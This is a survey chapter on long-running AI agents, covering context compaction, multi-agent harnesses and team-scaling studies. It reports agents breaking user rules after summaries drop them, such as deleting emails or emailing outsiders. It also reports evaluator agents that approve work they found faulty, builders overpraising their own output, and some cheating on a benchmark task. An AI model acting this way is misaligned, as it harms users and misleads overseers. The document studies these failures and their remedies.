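*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this kind of loss with nine tasks. Each begins with a rule, continues with routine work and ends with a request that would break the rule. Five of the rules are company policies that a model has no other reason to follow, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 limit on purchases. The other four forbid things that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's Social Security number. A program checks the agent's final command for the forbidden action. Seven models attempted each task three times under each condition, and the table gives the percentage of runs that broke the rule.

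| Model | Never given the rule | Rule in context | After one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 of 27 runs after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it had never received the rule. Chen suggests that the summary presents the forbidden request as ordinary pending work, but the difference may be chance. The difference between kinds of rule is much clearer. After compaction, violations of company policies rose from 0% to 50%, while violations of the other rules rose from 0% to 6%. Compaction therefore mostly causes violations of rules that a model has not also learned in training.

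A model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary omitted it. Some of these runs included text that Chen had planted to make the omission more likely, but when three judges rechecked 81 runs, the split was almost the same, at 0% and 40%. A direct test with GLM-5.1 also suggests that the missing rule caused the violations. The model never broke the rule when it had an uncompressed history of about 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and never once the rule was put back into the same summary.

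GLM's perfect score in the main test could mean that it is a careful agent or a careful summariser. To separate the two, Chen had each of three models continue from summaries written by each of the three. These are the percentages of violations on the five company policies:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
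| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

Every agent had few violations when it worked from GLM's summaries, while GLM itself broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. The summariser clearly matters more than the agent, but Chen goes slightly too far in concluding that only the summariser causes the failure. Among agents given DeepSeek's summaries, violation rates ranged from 33% to 93%. The individual figures are rough, since each cell had 15 runs.

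The summaries in these experiments were very short. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Real summaries are usually longer, so 30% is probably too high an estimate for a typical single compaction. But real histories are also far longer than a few thousand tokens. When Wang and colleagues increased the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries stayed about the same length. In one set of agent histories, the best summarisers kept about 90% of the rules at 10,000 tokens and progressively fewer as the history grew.

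The failure also occurred with LangMem, a memory library that developers use for agents. With its summarising component, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. GLM's success as a summariser therefore seems to depend on how the harness uses it.

### Task scores that barely move

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction often makes no measurable difference to the score on long tasks. They used one harness, OpenCode, on three kinds of work that can take an agent hours: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program from its executable file and documentation, and training a small language model.

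Harnesses usually compact an agent's record when it fills 90–95% of the context window. Salle and colleagues instead set fixed thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which changed how often each model compacted. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. Scores changed little across thresholds for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

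Each point on the paper-reproduction test comes from three papers with two runs each, so moderate losses could have gone unnoticed. The scores also exclude runs that produced no valid result. Even so, a model that compacts its record fifteen times and still reproduces a paper about as well can't be losing much that it needs for the task.

An agent that works from summaries of its record can lose the rules it was given. The program-rebuilding task had three: not copying the original program, not using the internet, and writing an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. A model counted the missing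 rules, and its counts agreed closely with those of a person who checked 110 summaries.

Salle and colleagues attribute the rise in dropped rules over a run to compounding, since a rule missing from one summary can't reappear in the next unless something restates it. Part of the rise may also come from a change in which models wrote the summaries. The GPT models compacted more often than Claude, so they make up a growing share of the later summaries, and they also dropped more rules.

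The same pattern appeared in 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions as the work went on. A model extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the session was compacted, and another model call checked whether the summary included each one. The summaries omitted 19% of the instructions overall. They omitted 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of the instructions on how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what to touch.

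### How both findings can be true

Chen agrees with Salle and colleagues that summaries lose rules, but they measured different consequences. An agent that has lost track of a half-written program can reread the file, which contains most of what the score depends on. It can't recover an instruction such as "send nothing until I have read it" this way, because no file contains it. Salle and colleagues suggest that rules are lost because the summariser keeps what it needs to continue the task, and rules are needed only to continue it correctly.

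A lost rule also does no harm until the agent has occasion to break it. Let $q$ be the chance that such an occasion arises, $s$ the chance that the summary keeps the rule, and $v$ the chance that an agent without the rule then breaks it. If agents always obey a rule they can see, the chance of a violation is

$$q\,(1-s)\,v$$

In Chen's tasks $q$ is 1, because every run ends with the forbidden request. The rule was in 90 of the 405 summaries the judge read, so $s$ is 0.22. With $v=0.38$, the formula gives a rate of 0.30. If the occasion arose in only one session in twenty, the rate would be 1.5%, and users could work for weeks before noticing that the summaries were leaving out their instructions.

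A violation then affects a benchmark score only if the benchmark penalises it. Salle and colleagues looked for cheating on the program-rebuilding task and found some, but it began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why those agents started to cheat.

Estimates of $s$ vary widely. Summaries kept 81% of instructions in the real coding sessions and about 69% of the rules in the first program-rebuilding summaries, but only 17% on average in the wider tests by Wang and colleagues. Those tests used mostly smaller open models. One of their three scenarios also joined an average of 128 separate chats into one history to reach 100,000 tokens, usually with the rule in the first message. A summariser might reasonably treat such a rule as part of a finished conversation, although it was worded to apply for the rest of the session. But the best summariser tested kept only 28.6%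 of the rules that occurred naturally in software projects, so artificial histories don't fully explain the low average.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to exempt rules from compaction. Chen's constraint pinning stores each rule separately and copies it word for word into the context after every compaction. Violations fell to 0% for all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of 84 permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, that resembled forbidden ones.

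Restating the instruction worked less well in the inbox experiment, where the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so the restated rule would have contradicted the rest of the context. The instruction was also conditional, and an agent told to wait for approval might take "continue" as approval. A ban on emailing outsiders has no such condition to misread.

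Pinning also requires the harness to identify which sentences are rules. It can protect rules in the system prompt by keeping that prompt, and instructions given at the start by keeping the user's first message word for word. But users also add instructions later. Wang and colleagues therefore used a separate extractor that searches for constraints and adds the ones it finds to the finished summary. This kept more than 90% of the rules, whereas prompting the ordinary summariser to look for constraints kept fewer than 40% in the chat histories.

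Some rules can be enforced by the harness instead of the model. For example, the harness could refuse every delete command until the user approves it in a separate window. That would have protected Yue's inbox whatever the summary contained, even when the agent ignored her messages. It wouldn't help with a rule such as "keep the tone friendly", which no simple program can check.

Salle and colleagues saved an agent's entire history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers did not test whether the file kept any rules from being lost. An agent has little reason to search for an instruction if nothing in its context suggests that one is missing. Short files written for the next context may work better than a complete record, and Anthropic's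 harness for software projects relies on such files when it resets the context.

### Checking a summary against the next steps

A critic could compare the summary with the history, but it could not predict which of the thousands of details will matter. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by delaying the switch to the summary. While one model call writes the summary, the agent continues working from its full history, usually for two to four steps. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before using it.

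In one of their examples, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file but keep them in another. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere. An agent working from the full history would have left the second file alone and started testing, so comparing its next steps with the summary would expose the mistake. About 90% of the failures they found were omissions, which are hard to detect by looking for contradictions.

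On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, this raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 20.4% to 29.2% at one threshold. Gains across all models and settings ranged from 1.3 to 8.8 points. Running the summariser in parallel without the judge made almost no difference to accuracy, so the improvement came from the judge's check. Much smaller judges did nearly as well, probably because the agent's next steps gave them something concrete to compare.

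These were small models, and on the software bugs they compacted after only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic recommends thresholds as low as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work, but the frontier models in the benchmarks above compacted at far greater lengths. The method can also miss rules that the agent won't need until later, because it detects only what the agent needs in the next few steps. Most of the errors Chen and colleagues traced did appear that soon, but the librarian's agent might draft another eighty replies before it has anything to send, and by then the original history would be gone.

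### Training agents to work from summaries

A model may leave important details out of its summaries simply because it has had too little training in writing them. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that wrote an agent's summaries, and the share of software bugs the agent fixed ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Salle and colleagues found that the best summariser also depends on the agent. Summaries by the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's.

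CompactionRL uses reinforcement learning on whole tasks that include compactions. The final reward for solving a task applies to both the agent's actions and its summaries. GLM-4.5-Air's success rate rose from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 software bugs and from 21.3% to 26.2% on a set of command-line tasks. When the researchers left the summaries out of the training signal, the rates were 64.5% and 21.7%. Most of the gain on bugs therefore came from practice in continuing from summaries, while the gain on command-line tasks came almost entirely from learning to write the summaries. The developers of GLM-5.2 have since used the method in training.

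A single reward at the end gives little indication of which summary helped. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal, based on how much a summary changes the agent's behaviour. After a compaction, the agent continues from the shortened context $\tilde h$. For each token it writes, the training program also calculates which tokens the same model would have favoured with the full history $h$. In simplified form, the distortion caused by a summary $m$ is

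$$D(m)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde h,x_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h,x_j)\big)\right]$$

$\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, $x_j$ is the text since the compaction, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning they are identical. The training rewards summaries with low distortion and also adjusts the agent's later actions towards those it would have taken with the full history.

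The small model Qwen3.5-4B reached 51.1% accuracy on software bugs, compared with 46.8% when trained on task success alone. On questions that require long searches, it reached 62.8%, compared with 58.2%, though that result varied by several points between runs. The reward for summaries helped little by itself and lowered accuracy on the search questions. The improvement came from combining it with the adjustment of later actions.

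Neither method specifically tests whether a summary keeps the user's rules. CompactionRL rewards solving the task, so a summary that drops "don't touch the billing code" loses no reward if the agent fixes the bug. CompactionRL also rebuilds the context without the user's original instruction, which survives only if the summary repeats it. RECAP keeps that instruction word for word. Its reward could in principle also protect rules given later, because the distortion is large if an agent would wait when given the full history but sends emails after compaction. This works only if the training tasks contain such rules and the rules affect the agent's behaviour before the next compaction.

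### Notes that collapse when rewritten

Some agents also keep notes on what they have learned, and a model rewrites the notes after each task. Most documents in the earlier rewriting experiments deteriorated over several rounds, but a single rewrite can delete almost all of an agent's notes. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps such as email. After 60 rewrites, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes.

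This is a single case with one note-keeping method, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen. The risk comes from having a model rewrite all the notes each time. The alternative, ACE, divides the notes into numbered items. One component attempts the task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes new items or changes to existing ones. An ordinary program then merges these into the list, so no single model call can replace all the notes. The program also counts how often each item helped or misled the agent, and removes near-duplicates.

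ACE outperformed the other methods of adapting an agent's context by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. Removing either the gradual updates or the component that draws the lessons lowered its performance. The tests measured task success, so they don't show whether the list would preserve a user's rules. A program could easily check that by confirming that each numbered rule is still present and unchanged, which it can't do once a summariser has worked the rule into a paragraph. But the list grows with every lesson, and once it no longer fits in the context window, a person or program has to choose which items to remove.

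## Software built by planner, builder and tester agents

A coding agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window. In 2025, engineers at the AI company Anthropic handled this with context resets, in which the harness discarded the whole conversation and started a fresh agent that continued from files the previous one had left. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes these files as progress notes, the code's version history and a list marking each feature as passing or failing. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled. Resets corrected this, while compaction, which summarizes the earlier conversation, was not enough on its own.

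That harness still needed a detailed specification from the user, and its programs often looked impressive but had bugs. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a successor with a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Anthropic, where Rajasekaran works on the Labs team, published the account in March 2026.

### How the three agents work together

One of his prompts was a single sentence. It asked for a program for making simple video games, with a level editor, an editor for sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects) and a mode for playing the result. The harness handled it in these steps:

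1. The planner expands the prompt into a specification. Here it listed 16 features and spread them over ten stages, called sprints.
2. Before each sprint, the builder proposes what it will build and how to check it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on what "done" means. The result is a sprint contract. The contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor.
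3. The builder writes the code, reviews its own work and hands it over.
4. The evaluator operates the running program through Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser. It clicks through the program as a user would and also checks the database. It then grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its minimum, the sprint fails and the builder receives a report on what went wrong.

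The agents communicate through files. One writes a file, and another reads it and replies in the same file or a new one. If a contract is stored this way, an agent can recover its exact wording after compaction by rereading the file.

Rajasekaran told the planner to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical instructions. He worried that a technical mistake in the specification would spread into all the later code, much as a bad outline spread through Re3's stories. The contracts supplied the missing detail one sprint at a time, when the builder already had working code from the earlier sprints.

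The evaluator runs the program, which gives it external feedback it could not get from reading the code. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary by another developer, reproduces two of the evaluator's findings. A tool for filling a rectangle placed tiles only where the user began and ended the drag, because nothing called the function that fills the area. A command to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. In both cases the necessary code existed, so a reviewer who only read it could easily have missed the fault.

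### One prompt, two programs

Rajasekaran also gave the prompt to a single agent using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. According to a blog summary, *anthropic agent harness design*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200.

The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its game did not work. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. The harness produced a playable game, though it still had faults, such as a wall too high to jump over and a character that sank into a platform. In both programs, users had to work out for themselves that they needed to create sprites before building a level.

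One engineer ran each version once on this prompt and judged the results himself, so this was not a controlled trial. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams with more than 1,900 runs, estimates that a success rate based on ten runs has a margin of error of about thirty percentage points. One run is therefore very weak evidence of how often a single agent would fail.

The comparison also changed several things at once. The harness had a much larger budget, a more ambitious specification, and a design guide that the planner read. The single agent could have tried 22 times for $200. If one attempt in ten produced a playable game, the chance of at least one success would be $1-0.9^{22}$, or about 90%. But someone would have to play up to 22 games to find it, so this approach would also need an evaluator.

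### Failures he observed

Builders confidently praised their own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre. This was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. Using a separate evaluator helped but did not by itself remove the leniency, which fits the evidence that models prefer their own text. Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work.

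The early evaluators also found real faults, then argued that they were unimportant and approved the work. Their tests were superficial and missed unusual cases. He read their logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with, and rewrote the prompt. After several rounds he considered the grading reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features. The $200 doesn't include this work, and a team building a different kind of product might have to repeat it.

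Other problems appeared in an experiment where a builder and an evaluator made web pages without a planner. The evaluator scored each page on design coherence, originality, technical execution and ease of use. Rajasekaran gave more weight to the first two because Claude already did well on the others. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours.

The builder and the evaluator both received the criteria, and the criteria influenced both. A phrase saying that the best designs are "museum quality" made the pages look more alike. Even the first version of a page, written before any feedback, was noticeably better than one made without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better initial prompt. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to one of the Self-Refine results.

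The scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The pages also tended to become more complicated with each round. Stopping early is not always best, though. For a Dutch art museum, the builder had produced a polished but conventional page by the ninth round, then replaced it in the tenth with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors walk through. Keeping every version and choosing among them at the end would allow for both cases, and it takes little extra work because the files already exist.

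### What newer models made unnecessary

Some components compensate for a weakness that the next model doesn't have. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up its work early, which made the context resets "dead weight". Rajasekaran had therefore left the resets out of the game-maker harness, which ran as one continuous session with automatic compaction.

He then tried to simplify the rest. He first removed a lot at once, but he couldn't match the original results or tell which parts had mattered. After that he removed one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, the builder no longer needed the work divided into sprints, and the evaluator could wait until the end of the build instead of grading every stage. He kept the planner because without it the builder started coding straight away and produced a program with fewer features.

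He used this simpler harness to build a program for recording and mixing music in a web browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124, and the builder worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The evaluator still found important gaps. In one round it found that users could not drag audio clips along the timeline, and in the next that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. It could not judge how the music sounded, because Claude can't hear.

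Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably alone. With Opus 4.6, the builder could handle more tasks by itself, and for those the evaluator was unnecessary overhead. This is plausible, but he doesn't describe a single-agent version of the music program, so the run doesn't show how much the remaining components added.

### How teams of agents fail

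Larger samples exist for older systems. ChatDev, from 2023, imitates a software company. Agents with roles such as chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester talk in pairs as they move through design, coding and testing. MetaGPT, from the same year, works more like an assembly line, with prompts based on the standard procedures for each job.

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces (complete records of runs) from ChatDev, MetaGPT and five other systems. The tasks included programming, mathematics and everyday jobs involving websites, files and apps. In their tests, the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, though each system was given different tasks.

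Six experts read 150 of the traces and sorted the failures they found into 14 kinds. Three annotators then labelled traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions, in three rounds of five traces each. Their agreement in the final rounds was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's model o1 labelled the full collection. On traces people had also labelled, its agreement with the human labels was 0.77. It missed 23% of the failures people had found, and about one in six of the failures it reported was not in the human labels.

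| Category | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), ignoring its requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

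The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of labelled failures, not of runs. Many of these failures could also happen to a single agent. Withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input both require a team, and together they account for less than 3% of the labelled failures.

The verification failures resemble those Rajasekaran saw. Many verifiers checked little more than whether the code would compile, even when prompted to check thoroughly. A chess program from ChatDev passed review without being tested against the rules of chess. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two categories. But it had 1.56 times as many in verification, probably because ChatDev has separate phases for review and testing.

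*MAESTRO* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about automatic labels. Failed runs often finish without an error message, and the paper's model judges disagreed about the causes of failure even when given the same output and the correct answer.

Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair two of the systems. In one version of ChatDev, they clarified the roles so that only senior agents could end a discussion. In another, they turned the chain into a loop that ended only when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with clearer roles and to 40.6% with the loop. These are 8, 11 and 13 tasks, so the gains are uncertain. On HumanEval's short programming problems, the corresponding rates were 89.6%, 90.3% and 91.5%.

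The other repair involved a pair of agents solving 200 maths problems. A better prompt with a section on checking raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Replacing the pair with a solver, a coder and a verifier gave 85.5%, which was not a significant gain. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove these failures, because even skilled people fail in a badly designed organisation. But their own figures show that the model matters a great deal. In 100 ChatDev runs with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the labels add up to 293 failures, compared with 801 for the smaller and older CodeLlama-7B. The collection includes no runs of a single agent on the same tasks, so it can't show whether using a team helped.

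### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the study of shared errors.) They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers the program simply joins together
- a central team, in which a coordinator assigns the work and checks the results
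- a peer team, in which all agents discuss their findings with each other
- a hybrid team, with a coordinator and some discussion between the others

The experiments used up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which gave 260 combinations. All had the same prompts and tools and a matched limit on computation. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

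| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Central, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Peer, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Peer, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Central, −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
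| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, so the task matters much more than having a team. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news, another could read the company's official filings, and a third could study its operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this work in sequence and ran out of room to go into depth.

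The Minecraft tasks can't be divided like this. To make a wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into position and crafts the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although each step depended on the last and everyone could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up computation that a single agent could have spent on the task. For the librarian's report, separate agents could study the visitor counts, the survey and the bus timetable, but one agent should probably write the argument.

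The software result is weak evidence either way. Each combination was tested on only 20 bugs, giving a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the drop from 52.2% to 51.1% could easily be chance. Every agent also had the same tools, so the experiment didn't test what an evaluator adds when it uses a program in a way the builder has not.

### How much errors grow in a team

Kim and colleagues report that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams, 7.8-fold in peer teams, 5.1-fold in hybrid teams and 4.4-fold in central teams. These figures are estimates, based on the text in the traces, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. They don't measure the increase in wrong answers. The figure for independent teams is hard to interpret, because their agents send each other no messages and the paper counts no coordination failures for them.

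Failed tasks increased only 1.1- to 1.3-fold. Across the six benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of tasks on average, single agents 53% and central teams 54%. A coordinator's checks seem to prevent most of the harm from merging unchecked answers, but they don't make the team more reliable overall than a single agent. A majority vote might have prevented as much harm in the independent teams with little extra computation.

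Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust result, but the evidence is weaker than that. In their statistical model, this effect is a term combining the single agent's success rate with the number of agents. The term lost significance after they corrected for testing 19 terms at once, and they treat it as only suggestive when allowing for the small number of benchmarks. The term that did survive shows that teams also do better on tasks that a single agent does well, which is less surprising.

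The threshold predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks. But peer teams still helped with office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%. The threshold is best treated as a rough guide for models of that generation, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Larger teams also spend more of their effort on communication. The number of reasoning turns $T$ grew with the number of agents $n$ roughly as

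$$T = 2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

For large teams, doubling the number of agents multiplies the turns by about 3.3, so with a fixed budget each agent can do less reasoning. Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents, although one of the models they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven.

### Later tests of larger teams

That limit may depend on how the agents share information. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post their findings to a common store instead of receiving everything that the others write. Nothing waits for a particular agent, so one that fails doesn't hold up the rest. On the web-research benchmark that Kim and colleagues had used, results with a small Qwen model kept improving as the number of agents grew to 128, while other designs showed the usual diminishing or negative returns. The paper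 attributes those returns to agents having to read an unlimited amount of text. Research suits this method because any agent can find a useful document at any time, whereas two agents that change the same program may break each other's work.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and then rose. But total use kept rising with team size, so teams of eight did not use the fewest tokens overall. Token use per agent also doesn't measure whether the application works.

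Other work from 2026 favours starting with one agent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison by Xu and others in which single agents with the same tools and documents often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the earlier scaling principles came from tests that didn't involve a user. It concludes that when agents serve users, using a team instead of a single agent needs to be justified.

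### When a second agent is worth its cost

A parallel helper is useful when the task divides into independent parts and someone can combine the results. An evaluator can be useful even when the task doesn't divide, but it has to catch faults that the builder leaves in its work and is able to fix.

The repair and damage rates for revision loops show how this depends on the builder. As before, $a$ and $f$ are the evaluator's acceptance rates, here for working and faulty programs, and $r$ and $s$ are the chances that an edit repairs a faulty program or breaks a working one. If the builder's program works with probability $p$, one round changes the chance of success by

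$$(1-p)(1-f)\,r \;-\; p\,(1-a)\,s$$

Suppose $a=0.9$, $f=0.3$, $r=0.7$ and $s=0.1$. The round adds 19 percentage points if the builder succeeds 60% of the time, but only 1.5 points if it succeeds 95% of the time. For a program worth $1,000 to its user, the round is worth about $190 with the weaker builder and $15 with the stronger one, so an evaluation that costs $30 is worthwhile only with the weaker builder. The same evaluator can therefore become a waste of money when a better model replaces the builder, as Rajasekaran found with the easier parts of his programs.

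The evaluator's accuracy can affect the gain as much as the builder's weakness does. If the evaluator only rereads the code and accepts 80% of faulty programs, the gain with the 60% builder falls from 19 points to 5. Letting the evaluator run the program is worthwhile if this lowers $f$, the share of faulty programs it accepts, enough to justify the extra time.

Developers can estimate these rates by removing one component at a time, as Rajasekaran did, but they need repeated runs to tell a real difference from chance. At $124 to $200 per run, ten runs of each of two versions would cost about $2,500 to $4,000, and each success rate would still be uncertain by about thirty percentage points. Smaller programs with automatic tests would allow many more runs for the same money, but those programs might be too easy to need an evaluator.

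## The daydreaming loop and the comparison with human imagination

Every pipeline so far has started with a request from someone, but Gwern Branwen's *LLM Daydreaming* (2025) proposed one that doesn't need one. Branwen asked why language models, despite all their knowledge, had apparently made no major discovery. He suggested this is partly because they process nothing until prompted, while people keep having ideas about things they aren't working on.

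### Two notes at a time

Suppose the librarian's computer holds 10,000 short notes about the town. The loop would run in the background:

1. A program draws two notes at random. One records that no bus runs on Sundays, and the other that a care home's minibus stands idle at weekends.
2. The writer looks for a deep, non-obvious connection. Its prompt suggests where to look, such as an analogy, a shared problem or a contradiction. Here it proposes that the minibus bring visitors to the library on Sundays.
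3. The critic scores the idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the idea scores well, the program adds it to the notes, and later draws can pick it.

Gwern thinks pairs are enough, because an accepted pair becomes a single note that can combine with a third. The loop would miss an idea that needs three notes if no two of them are interesting together, but he suspects such ideas are too rare to matter.

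He offers the prompts as hypothetical examples and doesn't report running the loop. The prompts don't set a passing score or let the writer answer that two notes are unrelated, although nearly every random pair is. The writer would therefore use most of its calls to make unrelated notes sound connected, and the critic would have to recognize that they aren't.

### Why Gwern expects it to work

The proposal draws on the brain's default mode network, a group of regions that become active when a person isn't concentrating on a task and that are strongly associated with daydreaming. Gwern finds the network's existence surprising, because an idle brain could simply go quiet. He also cites incubation, in which people solve a problem more easily after leaving it for a while. In his own experience, stray ideas stop during intensive work and surge when he takes a break. None of this is evidence that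 the brain pairs memories at random, and he presents the loop only as an example of what the answer might look like.

The loop also depends on ideas being easier to judge than to produce (the generation-verification gap). Gwern illustrates this with puns, which are easier to laugh at than to make. He doesn't expect the ideas to run out, because each accepted idea forms new pairs with everything already in the store. He cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which recombination keeps producing innovations even though the easiest ones come first.

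Gwern estimates the cost of daydreaming at no more than about 20 to 1, which seems to mean twenty units of background search for every unit of requested work. He bases this on "the human example" but doesn't show a calculation. He also writes that a good solution might cost about 100 times more per task, so the ceiling is only a guess. Few users would pay even 20 times more for an occasional insight, so he imagines expensive daydreaming systems whose best ideas become training data for small, cheap models.

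His main doubt about the method is that the search is "dangerously self-adversarial", and he asks in a parenthesis whether outside judges should review ideas before the program saves them. The loop searches for whatever its critic accepts, including ideas the critic accepts by mistake, as in the essay experiments.

### Five hundred good ideas among half a million bad ones

The danger is easier to see with numbers. The 10,000 notes form

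$$\frac{10{,}000\times 9{,}999}{2}\approx 50\text{ million}$$

pairs. Suppose, as an illustration, that one pair in 100,000 leads to a valuable idea, so the store contains about 500 of them. A critic that recognises all 500 and wrongly passes only 1% of the rest will also accept about 500,000 bad ideas. Only one accepted idea in a thousand is good.

A critic this accurate would be excellent in most of the earlier pipelines. It multiplies the odds that an idea is good by 100, but here those odds start at 1 to 100,000. For half of the accepted ideas to be good, the false-accept rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

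Several critics help a great deal if their errors are independent. The table assumes that each critic accepts 90% of good ideas, independently of the others.

| Critics | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, passing 1% of bad ideas | 450 | 500,000 | 0.09% |
| Two with independent errors | 405 | 5,000 | 7.5% |
| Three with independent errors | 365 | 50 | 88% |
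| Two, when the second passes 30% of the first one's mistakes | 405 | 150,000 | 0.27% |

The last row is closer to the evidence on judges that share errors, so adding more language models may help far less than it does in the rows that assume independent errors.

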